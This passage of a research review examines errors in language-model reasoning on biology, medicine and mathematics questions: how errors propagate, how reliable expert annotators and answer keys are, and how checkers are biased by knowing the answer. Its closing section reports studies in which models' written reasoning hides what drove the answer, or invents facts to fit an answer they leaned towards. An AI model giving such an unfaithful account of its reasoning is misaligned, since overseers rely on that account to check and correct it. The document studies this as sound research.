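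They sorted the errors on AIME and GPQA into three groups:

- unused errors, which no conclusion relies on;
- neglected errors, which a correct final answer relies on;
- faithful errors, which a wrong final answer relies on.

"Faithful" here describes only the path from an error to a wrong answer. Across the three reasoning models, 79.6 per cent of errors were unused, 6.0 per cent neglected and 14.4 per cent faithful. These figures weight each combination of model and question set equally. If every error is weighted equally instead, the faithful share is about 11 per cent.

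The results for GPQA, the set that includes biology, also cover two models not specially trained for long reasoning. The error counts per chain are calculated from the published totals and the 198 questions.

| Model | Errors per chain | Unused | Neglected | Faithful | Faithful errors per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 17.2 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 14.8 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 1.2 |
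| GPT-oss-120B (reasoning) | 7.1 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2.2 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% | 1.2 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, made about seven times as many errors as V3 on these questions, but almost the same number led to wrong answers (243 for R1 and 241 for V3). The percentage of R1's errors that led to wrong answers is therefore low because it made many additional errors and abandoned most of them, not because fewer errors did harm.

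Lee and colleagues inspected 30 unused errors to find out why they went unused. In 12 cases the model had switched to a different approach, in 10 it had corrected the step, and in 3 it had rejected an assumption on which the step rested. Another 2 errors were facts irrelevant to the problem, which is the closest match to the lactose claim in a strain without a repressor. The remaining 3 had in fact been used, but the automatic annotation had missed a link.

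Such corrections happen well before the model reaches a first answer, a stage that *First Try Matters* did not analyse. On average, reasoning models checked an intermediate step 19.1 times per chain and a finished answer 6.1 times. When they explicitly corrected a step, the share of valid steps rose from 64 per cent before the correction to 84 per cent after.

The split between neglected and faithful errors is much less certain than the size of the unused group. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as annotator, the unused share of DeepSeek-R1's errors on AIME stayed near 89 per cent, but the faithful share fell from 7.0 to 1.1 per cent. People also checked 153 flagged errors, agreeing with 61 per cent, partly agreeing with 19 per cent and rejecting 20 per cent. A valid step wrongly flagged as an error will usually look harmless, which inflates the unused and neglected groups.

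### Why the two studies disagree

Subject matter alone cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies use AIME 2024. It does change how much an error affects the answer, but not in a consistent direction. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the faithful share was 63 per cent on AIME and 38 per cent on GPQA, while for DeepSeek-V3 it was 10 per cent on AIME and 60 per cent on GPQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPQA's four answer options help a model reach the right answer despite an error. This fits the Qwen figures but not the DeepSeek ones.

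The choice of model explains more. Small models often failed to recover from the altered number, and on GPQA a far larger share of errors ended in wrong answers for the two models without reasoning training. But Liao and colleagues' main finding also comes from a reasoning model, and they report the same gap in larger ones.

The studies disagree mostly because they define an error differently. Liao and colleagues treat a long opening passage as the first step, and count it as wrong if the model cannot yet answer from it. Lee and colleagues count any single invalid statement in the chain as an error. In a chain with ten abandoned errors and one fatal one, most of the errors were harmless, but an error still led to the wrong answer, so the chain supports both conclusions. The percentages do not contradict each other because they have different denominators.

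Neither study directly tests whether an early false fact causes a wrong conclusion. Lee and colleagues do not report whether what happens to an error depends on its position, and they did not change any steps. Their links record what the text appears to rely on, so an error that appears unused could still have influenced what the model wrote next.

### Replacing earlier answers with correct ones

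Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, tested something closer to a chain of facts, using 967 general-knowledge questions that each break down into four smaller ones. Ten trained students checked the questions and answers over about 300 hours. Few of the questions involve medicine or biology.

One question asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many committees of three can be formed from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, who came from Ireland. There are 35 possible committees, which gives 1933, the year Fine Gael was founded. A model that wrongly calculated 42 committees would get 1926, the year Fianna Fáil was founded, and Fianna Fáil is also among the options.

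The models answered each small question under two conditions, given either the correct answers to the earlier questions or their own earlier answers, right or wrong. The difference in error rate between the two conditions is the effect of the earlier errors. Without written reasoning, the average error rate at the fourth step was 33.0 per cent with the models' own answers, 4.7 percentage points higher than with the correct ones.

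So most failures at the fourth step, 28.3 of the 33.0 points, would have happened even with correct premises. The last question was harder than the earlier ones. Someone who saw only that errors became more frequent towards the end could easily have attributed the whole increase to earlier mistakes carrying forward.

The 4.7 points are an average over all questions, including those where the earlier answers were already right. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got each of the first three steps wrong between 9 and 15 per cent of the time. If these errors were independent, about a third of the questions would have reached the fourth step with at least one wrong answer. If the whole effect came from those questions, it would be about 14 points among them. That is still modest, perhaps because the options give clues. In the example, all four options are Irish parties, so a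 model that had picked the wrong country could detect the mismatch.

Gu and colleagues also compared models' answers to the small questions with their answers to the full one. Written reasoning raised accuracy on the full question by 21.9 points when a model had answered all four small questions correctly, but made almost no difference when it had got three of them wrong. Written reasoning helped models combine facts but did little to make up for missing ones.

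### Errors about facts the model knows

A false step does not always mean that a model lacks the fact. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2,500 questions from a dataset used for mathematical training. A much larger Qwen model read each reasoning chain that had a wrong answer and located the faulty step. If the error was factual, the larger model wrote a separate question about that fact and asked the small model in a fresh context.

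In nearly 70 per cent of the failures, the small model answered the separate question correctly. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, these cases made up 22.8 per cent of all questions, gaps in knowledge made up 3.8 per cent, and steps that conflicted with the context made up the remaining failures, at 7.1 per cent. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge instead, the share of failures with a correct separate answer was lower, at about 59 per cent, but still a majority.

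Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the model, but chance could explain part of the result. A model that gets a fact right nine times out of ten will occasionally get it wrong in a chain of reasoning and then usually get it right when asked again. To measure the effect of context, researchers would have to ask for the fact repeatedly, both inside and outside the chain.

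Another of their tests gives better evidence that context can do harm. The large Qwen model added conditions that were on topic but irrelevant to the solution to mathematics questions. On grade-school problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 89.7 to 75.1 per cent, and that of the Thinking version from 94.8 to 81.5 per cent, so extra text can cause errors without being false.

If the result holds in biology, an annotator who marks "allolactose tightens the repressor's grip" as false cannot infer that the model has never learned how allolactose works. Asking the model about allolactose separately would be an easy way to test this. The result also makes it less likely that missing knowledge usually causes both the false steps and the wrong answers, at least in small models doing mathematics.

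The idea that an early error leads to further false claims predates reasoning models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" first and then gave a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 10,733 is not prime, then gave the false factorisation 3 × 3,577. When asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it answered no. In such separate checks, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-4 87 per cent.

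Here the early error was the answer itself, and the false facts supporting it came afterwards, which is the reverse of the order in the lactose chain. Also, every claim in the recognition test was false, so a model that tended to reject claims in general would have scored well.

When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, the models no longer made any errors on the senator questions, and their error rate on the prime number questions fell to 10 per cent or less. The instruction stopped the models from committing to an answer early, but it also let them do more reasoning before they answered, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

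Some snowballing remained. In one chain, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, including one to city C that did not exist, and relied on that flight in the next step. In a separate session, ChatGPT correctly identified that there was no such flight. As in the lactose chain, the error spread from a false premise that the model could have rejected.

### Regenerating suspect steps with evidence

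In the PULSE experiment, Zhao and colleagues correct reasoning steps in medicine and biology while the model is still writing. They use a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal states (the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next). For each finished step, the probe measures how far these lists move between layers and how sharply they change direction. False steps tended to produce larger changes in the middle and later layers. The probe was trained on labels that marked whether each step itself contained false claims, regardless of whether an earlier step was wrong.

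If the probe flags a step, the system searches a collection of factual statements for the step's keywords. It adds the best match to the model's input and has the model write the step again, with earlier steps unchanged. The model then continues from the new version.

The table gives accuracy for the version that places the evidence before the question. The comparison method, IRCoT, retrieves evidence at every step.

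| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B: no retrieval | Flagged steps | Every step | Llama 3.1-8B: no retrieval | Flagged steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 57.0% | 81.7% | 85.3% | 62.0% | 83.7% | 87.7% |
| JAMA clinical cases | 50.3% | 58.8% | 53.9% | 53.5% | 57.8% | 58.3% |
| MMLU-Pro health | 57.2% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 62.2% |
| MMLU-Pro biology | 72.5% | 76.4% | 72.8% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.7% |

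On biology, the gain was 3.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues report that PULSE performs as well as retrieving at every step, with 72 per cent fewer retrieval calls. That reduction is the average for Llama, which went from 7.7 calls per question to 2.2. For Qwen, it was about 46 per cent.

The gains do not measure the harm done by false steps, partly because the probe is often wrong. On the biology questions, only 36 per cent of the steps it flagged in Qwen's chains and 61 per cent in Llama's contained a factual error, so many of the rewritten steps were already correct. The evidence also stays in the model's input after the rewriting and can help with every later step. An improved answer may therefore result as much from the added evidence as from the repair of the flagged step.

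A control experiment on the JAMA cases helps separate the effect of retrieving evidence from the effect of choosing where to use it. When the system picked steps at random, with a 55 per cent chance for each, Qwen's accuracy rose from 50.3 to 55.3 per cent. When the probe chose the steps, with a similar number of retrievals, accuracy reached 58.8 per cent. Roughly 5 of the 8.5 points came from having evidence at all, and 3.5 from adding it at better-chosen steps. The 3.5-point gain is the better evidence that false steps were causing wrong answers, although random selection also picks about half of the false steps.

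The evidence was also better suited to the model's mistakes than what a biologist would usually find by searching the literature. GPT-5.1 wrote the statements for each question set using the question, the correct answer and a reasoning chain from the model being tested, so that the statements would cover likely misconceptions. Zhao and colleagues then removed statements that gave away an answer.

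Retrieval from a general collection of medical textbooks instead made the answers worse. On 500 JAMA cases, accuracy fell from 51.4 per cent without retrieval to 47.6 per cent with PULSE and 45.4 per cent with retrieval at every step. The textbooks often lacked the necessary detail, and passages on related subjects distracted the model. StatPearls, a better-matched public collection, slightly raised accuracy on 600 MedQA questions, from 61.7 to 63.5 per cent, or 11 more correct answers.

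One JAMA case shows how a relevant statement can mislead a model when it is supplied too early. An eight-year-old girl has unusual membranes on both retinas, and the correct response is to take a family history and order genetic tests. PULSE flagged the second step of Qwen's reasoning, where Qwen could not explain the membranes' spiky appearance. PULSE then supplied the fact that such membranes occur in neurofibromatosis type 2, an inherited disease, and Qwen chose the tests. An older probe, ReProbe, flagged the first step and retrieved a statement that early surgery can improve vision in patients with this disease. Qwen then identified the disease and mentioned genetic testing, but it recommended surgery before anyone had confirmed the diagnosis.

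## How far expert labels can be trusted

Studies of reasoning chains usually treat expert labels as the truth and measure the model against them, but the labels can also be wrong. Checking whether two annotators agree is easy. Testing their accuracy requires claims whose correct labels are already known, and these are harder to find because, for many biological claims, an expert's judgment can be checked only against another expert's.

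### Agreement between reviewers

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compares reviewers sentence by sentence. Its CELS dataset contains arguments that early versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The 55 surgical questions have two possible answers each. Each model wrote one argument for each answer, so half of the arguments defend the wrong one. A surgical resident and a British general practitioner flagged every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously faulty. They worked independently, except on five questions where the resident could see the practitioner's conclusions.

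Of the 2,383 surgical sentences, both reviewers passed 1,306 and both flagged 598. They disagreed on the other 479, about 20 per cent. Two people who flagged sentences at random, as often as these reviewers did, would still agree on a little over half, compared with the 80 per cent here. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Here it is between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how the disputed flags divide between the two reviewers.

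The reviewers agreed less about errors than about sound sentences. Of the 1,077 sentences that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only 56 per cent. The error rate in these arguments is therefore 25 per cent if an error counts only when both reviewers flagged it, and 45 per cent if one is enough. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, since reviewers may differ on whether a true sentence is misleading.

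Recchia and colleagues excluded the disputed sentences when they tested models, so the models' scores apply to the clearer cases. The labels for those cases are fairly reproducible. In a sample of 168 undisputed sentences, a majority vote of three clinicians matched the label 91 per cent of the time. This agreement does not prove the labels correct, because clinicians who learned from the same textbooks can share a mistake.

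Agreement is weaker still on where an error begins. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a pilot, six annotators marked 18 of these solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86 per cent on whether the reasoning contained an error. They named the same first error step only 43 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent allowing a difference of one step. Much of the disagreement was about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and drops it. The team decided that a false claim made along the way counts as an error, but dropping an approach does not.

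In the main study, physicists marked most of the solutions, and two language models separately debated all of them. When the physicists and the models both identified a first error step, they chose the same one 51 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for random choices. Despite this much disagreement, an average over hundreds of chains, such as the average first error position of step 2.7 in the MR-Ben biology solutions, can still be accurate if annotators place the error too early about as often as too late. A claim about where one particular chain went wrong needs support from more than one annotator.

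### Clinicians on questions that GPT-4 failed

Recchia and colleagues also built Adversarial MedQA from 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 got 80 per cent of them wrong according to the answer key. For each question, two clinicians read the model's long answer, gave their own answer and criticised the model's reasoning. They could search the internet but could not see the key. An international medical resident answered every question, and nine other clinicians shared the work of the second clinician.

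The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Even so, each clinician's answers matched the key only 51 to 59 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the five options would match it 20 per cent of the time.

The selection favoured hard questions and those with a faulty answer key, so these figures do not show that doctors are wrong about half of all exam questions. Questions with a faulty key were more likely to be selected because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail it. Flawed questions had similarly inflated o1's apparent errors on the same benchmark. On 97 of the 319 questions here, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether both clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they set these questions aside as unreliable.

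The clinicians did not know at first that the questions were hard for the model. Before the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that it got only about 20 per cent right. The resident's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1 to 57.6 per cent, and the resident's agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6 to 57.6 per cent. For the other clinicians, both rates barely changed, from 53.7 to 54.1 per cent.

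The resident had apparently been giving the model's answers too much credit. Easier questions probably don't explain the change, since the other clinicians did no better on the same questions. Practice could explain some of it, however, and both differences are only just statistically significant (p = 0.037 and 0.034). Only one of the ten people was affected, so the result is a reason to record what annotators know about the model, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge usually matters.

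Clinicians were also lenient markers on the 222 questions left after the unreliable ones were removed. An individual clinician accepted 92 per cent of the model's sound solutions but recognised only 44 per cent of the flawed ones. A Claude model compared clinicians' explanations of the errors in 125 flawed solutions with the reference explanations and judged that they matched 34 per cent of the time. If markers this lenient worked alone on chains of biology reasoning, they would count too few errors, and fluent but false explanations would be among the errors they were most likely to miss.

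### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Answer keys in biology have also turned out to be unreliable, which limits their use for checking annotators. The best-known dispute is over *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The original reviewers did not have to check an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

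FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the published literature. It estimated that about 29 per cent were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In response, Phan and colleagues conducted their own reviews and estimated the rate at 15.4 per cent for the whole benchmark and about 18 per cent for biology, chemistry and health.

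Much of the gap may come from how each group counted errors. Phan and colleagues' 18 per cent would rise to 25 per cent if one dissenting reviewer were enough to count a question as flawed. The error rate in the surgical arguments similarly depends on whether one vote or two is required to count a flaw. FutureHouse also counted misleading answers, which a more lenient reviewer might accept. But even at the lower figure, nearly one answer in five was in doubt.

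Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), working at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the whole HLE benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the reference explanation separately. Language models attempted each question eight times, and experts inside the company made the final decision. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had correct answer keys and needed changes only to the explanation.

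Among the biology and medicine items that failed the first check, more than 92 per cent had a valid question, but 38.2 per cent had a wrong answer and 66.4 per cent had a faulty explanation. Faulty explanations matter because some protocols have annotators compare a model's reasoning chain with a reference solution. The most common fault in the biology explanations was missing information, so an annotator who followed one closely could mark a model down for including a step that the reference had left out.

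Correcting the benchmark raised models' accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on the items where Zhai and colleagues had revised the question or answer, with GPT-5.2 rising from 14 to 52 per cent. Some of this gain could be circular, because language models had helped to identify suspect items and propose corrections. If their suggestions shifted the new answers towards the answers models tend to produce, scores would rise whether or not the new answers were correct.

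Older benchmarks have the same problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, the source of MR-Ben's biology questions, contain errors. The answer key was wrong for 33 per cent of the virology questions that the study analysed.

### Looking for an error that is not there

Suppose the key for the lactose question wrongly gave "falls" as the answer. A model writes that allolactose makes the repressor bind less tightly, that the repressor leaves the operator, and that the enzyme level therefore rises. Every step is true. Under the MR-Ben rules, though, the solution counts as incorrect because its answer doesn't match the key, and the annotator has to find its first wrong step.

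A confident biologist would report the question as faulty. An annotator who trusts the answer key will instead look for the least familiar step, and may well choose the one about allolactose, because the tryptophan repressor behaves in the opposite way. The annotator would then label a true statement false and write a correction that reverses it. The annotator would be less likely to suspect the original lactose chain, despite its false second step, because it matches the key.

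Under some protocols, an error in the answer key also produces errors in the step labels. *VersaPRM* uses a language model to label steps, and its published prompt counts a step as bad if it "contradicts the ground truth answer". If the key is wrong, a correct conclusion reached by sound reasoning counts as bad. The PULSE instructions give some protection because they ruled out marking a step wrong only for contradicting the key.

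Wrong keys become a bigger problem as models improve. Let *f* be the share of questions with a wrong key and *e* the model's error rate on the rest, and suppose the model answers the wrongly keyed questions correctly. The share of its apparent errors that are really errors in the key is then

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*e*).

If 5 per cent of answer keys are wrong, those keys account for 12 per cent of the answers marked wrong for a model that fails 40 per cent of the questions with correct keys, and 51 per cent for a model that fails only 5 per cent of them. Annotators studying the stronger model's "wrong" answers would spend about half of their time looking for mistakes that do not exist. These figures are too high if models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps because they learned the same misconception as the person who wrote it.

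### Checkers who know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues measured how much a supplied answer influences a checker, although their checkers were language models, not people. Of the 237 physics solutions they used, 130 were sound, 83 had flawed reasoning and a wrong answer, and 24 had flawed reasoning but a right answer. Eight models looked for errors, first without the answer and then with the true answer, which the prompt described as known to be correct. Seven of them then repeated the task with a false answer that the prompt also described as known to be correct.

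| Solutions | Answer given to the checkers | Compared with | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, wrong answer (83) | True answer | No answer | +29.9 points |
| Flawed, right answer (24) | True answer | No answer | −8.3 points |
| Flawed, wrong answer (82) | The solution's own wrong answer | True answer | −65.9 points |
| Sound, right answer (50) | Another model's wrong answer | True answer | +58.0 points |

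The last row corresponds to the lactose problem with the wrong key. The checkers made 199 new false reports of errors in sound solutions, and 83 per cent of these placed the error in a reasoning step rather than the conclusion. In the third row, a wrong key agrees with a wrong solution, and the checkers found fewer errors than they had with no key. In 177 cases a checker had located the exact first error without a key, but it passed 98 of those solutions when the wrong key matched them. People may resist a wrong key better than these models did, since a physicist who is sure of a derivation might trust it over the key.

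Giving checkers the true answer helped them a lot, but only with solutions whose own answer was wrong. For the 24 flawed solutions with a right answer, average detection fell, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a drop of 19.6 points to a gain of 3.0, so the study does not establish that the true answer made checkers worse. An overall score can hide this weakness. Flagging every solution with a wrong answer, without reading the reasoning, would give a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on flawed and on sound solutions) of 0.888, compared with 0.796 for the average checker who had the true answer, yet it would miss all 24 of these flawed solutions.

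Most of those 24 errors did little harm. The model had repaired or abandoned eight of them, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. The people who prepared the reference labels had the answers, which could have led them to overlook other cases.

Knowing the answer also moved the checkers' marks towards the end of the solution. Among all the flawed solutions, the share flagged after the true first error rose from 21 to 35 per cent, and the share flagged exactly at that error rose from 26 to 38 per cent. Checkers would produce this pattern if they worked backwards from a bad conclusion and stopped at a step that relies on the error before reaching the error itself. Yeadon and colleagues consider that explanation plausible but did not test it. If biologists check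 reasoning in the same way, they will tend to mark an early false premise too late in the chain when a study gives them the answers.

### People and right answers with bad reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on mathematics solutions that had the right answer but doctored reasoning, with a premise or step removed, the steps shuffled, or the argument replaced with a circular one. The 195 human participants, American adults without specialist training, solved 81 per cent of a set of grade-school problems and recognised 75 per cent of the doctored solutions as flawed. They took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem.

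Nine models solved nearly all the problems, including harder ones the people did not see, but many were poor at grading solutions. OpenAI's o1 recognised 25 per cent of the doctored solutions, GPT-5 52 per cent, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, 83 per cent. The models often worked out the answer and then accepted the solution because its answer matched theirs. In four open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the right answer with a wrong one and left the reasoning unchanged. This reversed between 50 and 87 per cent of the mistaken passes.

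Human graders therefore seem less easily swayed by a right answer, at least in simple mathematics. But none of the four flaws is a false statement about the world, the kind of error that matters most in the lactose chain. People also did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step, which suggests that human annotators will miss many of the omissions common in answers about biological pathways.

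Experts can also be misled by a right conclusion. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, programmers reviewed arguments by GPT-4 about whether a piece of code worked. A programmer's account of the flaw matched the reference account 60 per cent of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but 26 per cent of the time when it reached the right verdict for bad reasons. Recchia and colleagues found that both programmers and models often missed subtle errors when the verdict was right, though they add that experts may simply disagree about what is wrong with such arguments.

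### Marking with the answer hidden

One remedy is to hide the model's answer from annotators. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from each reasoning chain and asked annotators which option the remaining text supported, or whether it was inconclusive. The chains came from Llama and Qwen models answering questions on history, government and general facts in six languages. If the annotator's choice differs from the model's, the reasoning does not support the answer.

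People working in pairs made 72 of these annotations. They agreed on the supported option in 80 per cent of cases (kappa 0.70), but on whether the reasoning was coherent in only 70 per cent (kappa 0.39). A Llama model then applied the same procedure to about 65,000 chains. In English, it found a mismatch in 1 to 3 per cent of all chains, and in 3 to 13 per cent of those with a wrong answer. The model's figures are less certain than the human annotations, because in a test on 24 chains it chose the same option as the people only 62.5 per cent of the time.

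Hiding the answer tests whether the conclusion follows from the steps, so this design would catch a mismatch like the one in DeepSeek-R1's chain about the vomiting baby. It would miss the error in the lactose chain, because the false claim about allolactose supports the conclusion. An annotator who reads steps 1 to 4 and follows the argument will choose "falls", as the model did, so someone still has to check the facts.

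It is also difficult to hide the answer from an expert, who may already know it. A microbiologist, for example, knows how lactose affects β-galactosidase before reading the model's reasoning. Hiding the answer works best on questions the annotator could not have answered alone, but those are also the questions on which the annotator is least able to spot a false fact from memory.

Marking twice avoids some of this trade-off. The annotator marks the chain without the answer key, and the researchers save those marks before the annotator sees the key and revises. When Yeadon and colleagues did this with their eight models, the models located the exact first error in 42 per cent of flawed solutions, compared with 26 per cent without the key. They now flagged 94 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions that they had passed before, but only 18 per cent of the flawed ones with right answers, and they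 withdrew some correct flags. The key still influences the second marks, but comparing them with the saved first marks shows what it changed. Human experts may not revise in the same way.

### When models outscore the annotators

Models now outperform experts on many tests where experts once did better. According to *FrontierScience* (2026), GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on GPQA in 2023, against 70 per cent for experts, and GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent two years later. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports a comparison of 27 models in which OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on a test of practical virology knowledge. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

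Up to five experts attempted each problem in BioMysteryBench, a set of data-analysis problems from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that none of them solved 23 of the problems, and that Claude Mythos Preview had a 30 per cent success rate on those. Researchers could still grade the answers because, as Vals AI explains, the problems use real datasets with identifying details removed, such as the origin of a sample, and the model has to recover them. A correct answer does not show that each step of the analysis was sound, and an expert who could not solve the problem may struggle to judge the steps.

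A weaker expert may mark down true claims that are unfamiliar and approve false ones that sound right. Even an annotator whose skill stays the same becomes less useful as models make fewer errors. If an annotator catches 80 per cent of false steps and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones, a larger share of the flags will be wrong as false steps become rarer.

| False steps in the chains | Flags that are correct |
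|---|---|
| 22% (as in the PULSE biology data) | 82% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 2% | 25% |

At the lowest error rate, three out of four of an annotator's flags would be wrong. Counting only the steps that two annotators both flag would bring the share of correct flags back up to 84 per cent, but would miss 36 per cent of the false steps. This assumes that the two make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for people with the same training.

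Checking a claim can be much easier than producing it. Few biologists could have predicted how far the mutant lac repressor would reduce leakage, but any of them can look it up in the paper by Gatti-Lafranconi and colleagues. If a chain of reasoning cites a source for each fact, an annotator who can read the sources can check the facts without knowing how to answer the question. In the study by Sun and colleagues, lay people were likewise faster at grading than at solving.

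In Adversarial MedQA, clinicians still disagreed with the answer key on nearly half of the questions after half an hour with the internet. This result may not apply to checking a single fact, because the clinicians had to choose the best of five answers. That often means weighing several true findings against each other, which no single reference can settle. Looking up what allolactose does to a repressor is a narrower task with a definite result.

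The reply is therefore strongest for single factual claims that a source addresses directly, and weaker for omissions and for research questions where published evidence is missing or conflicting. Tewari and colleagues conceded that a link missing from a curated network can still be real. Citations also add work, because an annotator has to check that the paper exists, that it supports the claim, and that the result holds in the cell type or species under discussion.

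Experts may still find errors in the work of a model that scores well on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report that 171 of the 750 LifeSciBench research tasks were not passed by any model. Some of these failures may be due to faults in the rubrics, as the history of Humanity's Last Exam suggests. A second scientist could check by comparing the failed responses with the data supplied for each task, and would not need to outperform the model in virology or on exams.

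## Whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect what produced the model's answer. It is separate from truth. A model may have memorised that lactose raises the level of β-galactosidase, answer from memory, and add a textbook account of the repressor, even though that account played no part in producing the answer. Every step would be true, but the chain would be unfaithful. The lactose chain with the false second step could be faithful if a mistaken belief about allolactose led the model to answer "falls", or unfaithful if the model leaned towards "falls" from the start and wrote a step to fit.

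An expert who marks step 2 as false cannot tell these two cases apart, because the text is the same in both. Researchers try to distinguish them by changing the question or the input and seeing what happens to the answer and the steps.

### Reversed questions

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that when prompts were worded to bias models' answers, the models' explanations did not reveal the source of the bias. It left open whether explanations also omit what influenced an answer when nobody has deliberately biased the prompt.

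Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with 4,834 pairs of ordinary yes-or-no questions. Each pair asked for the same comparison in both directions, such as whether film X came out later than film Y and whether Y came out later than X, so exactly one answer had to be yes. Fifteen models answered each question ten times with written reasoning. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

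- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points;
- the question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had two such pairs (0.04 per cent). All these models are now several generations old.

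In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 63 per cent of the time. The printed chain for this second question did not mention the hemispheres and instead stated that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

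In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts rather than its argument, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. An annotator who saw only one of the chains would mark the false date as the first error step and conclude that it caused the wrong answer. The model's answer to the reversed question suggests that it leaned towards yes or no first and that the date followed from this. Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim to have proved this order, since a question's wording may affect which date a model recalls. But they could partly predict the lean from the model's internal states before the reasoning began. In a median of 18 per cent of unfaithful pairs, the model switched arguments without changing its facts, which a difference in recall cannot explain.

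A chain can also be incomplete without giving a false reason. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases where a reasoning model's chain omitted important parts of its decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model did. Tools for inspecting the model's internals gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying it. A false or illogical step gives an expert reason to distrust the argument, but even if the expert finds no such step, the model may have reached its answer another way.

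### BioReason and its first step

Models built for biological data allow a more direct test, because their reasoning chains often begin by describing the data, and a researcher can compare that description with the input. BioReason combines Evo2, a model trained on DNA, with a language model from the Qwen3 family. Evo2 converts DNA into lists of numbers, called representations, which the language model receives together with text. Each question contains a reference stretch of DNA, a variant of it, and text naming the chromosome, a biological pathway and the affected gene. BioReason then writes a chain and names a disease. For *BioReason*, Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) took 1,449 such questions from KEGG and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the chains for training.

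In one example, BioReason wrote ten steps about a mutation in *PFN1*, the gene for profilin-1, a protein that helps assemble the actin filaments of the cell's skeleton. The steps began with a change from C to G in the gene, then moved to faulty profilin-1, impaired actin, disrupted transport along the fibres of motor neurons and the degeneration of those neurons. BioReason correctly answered amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS).

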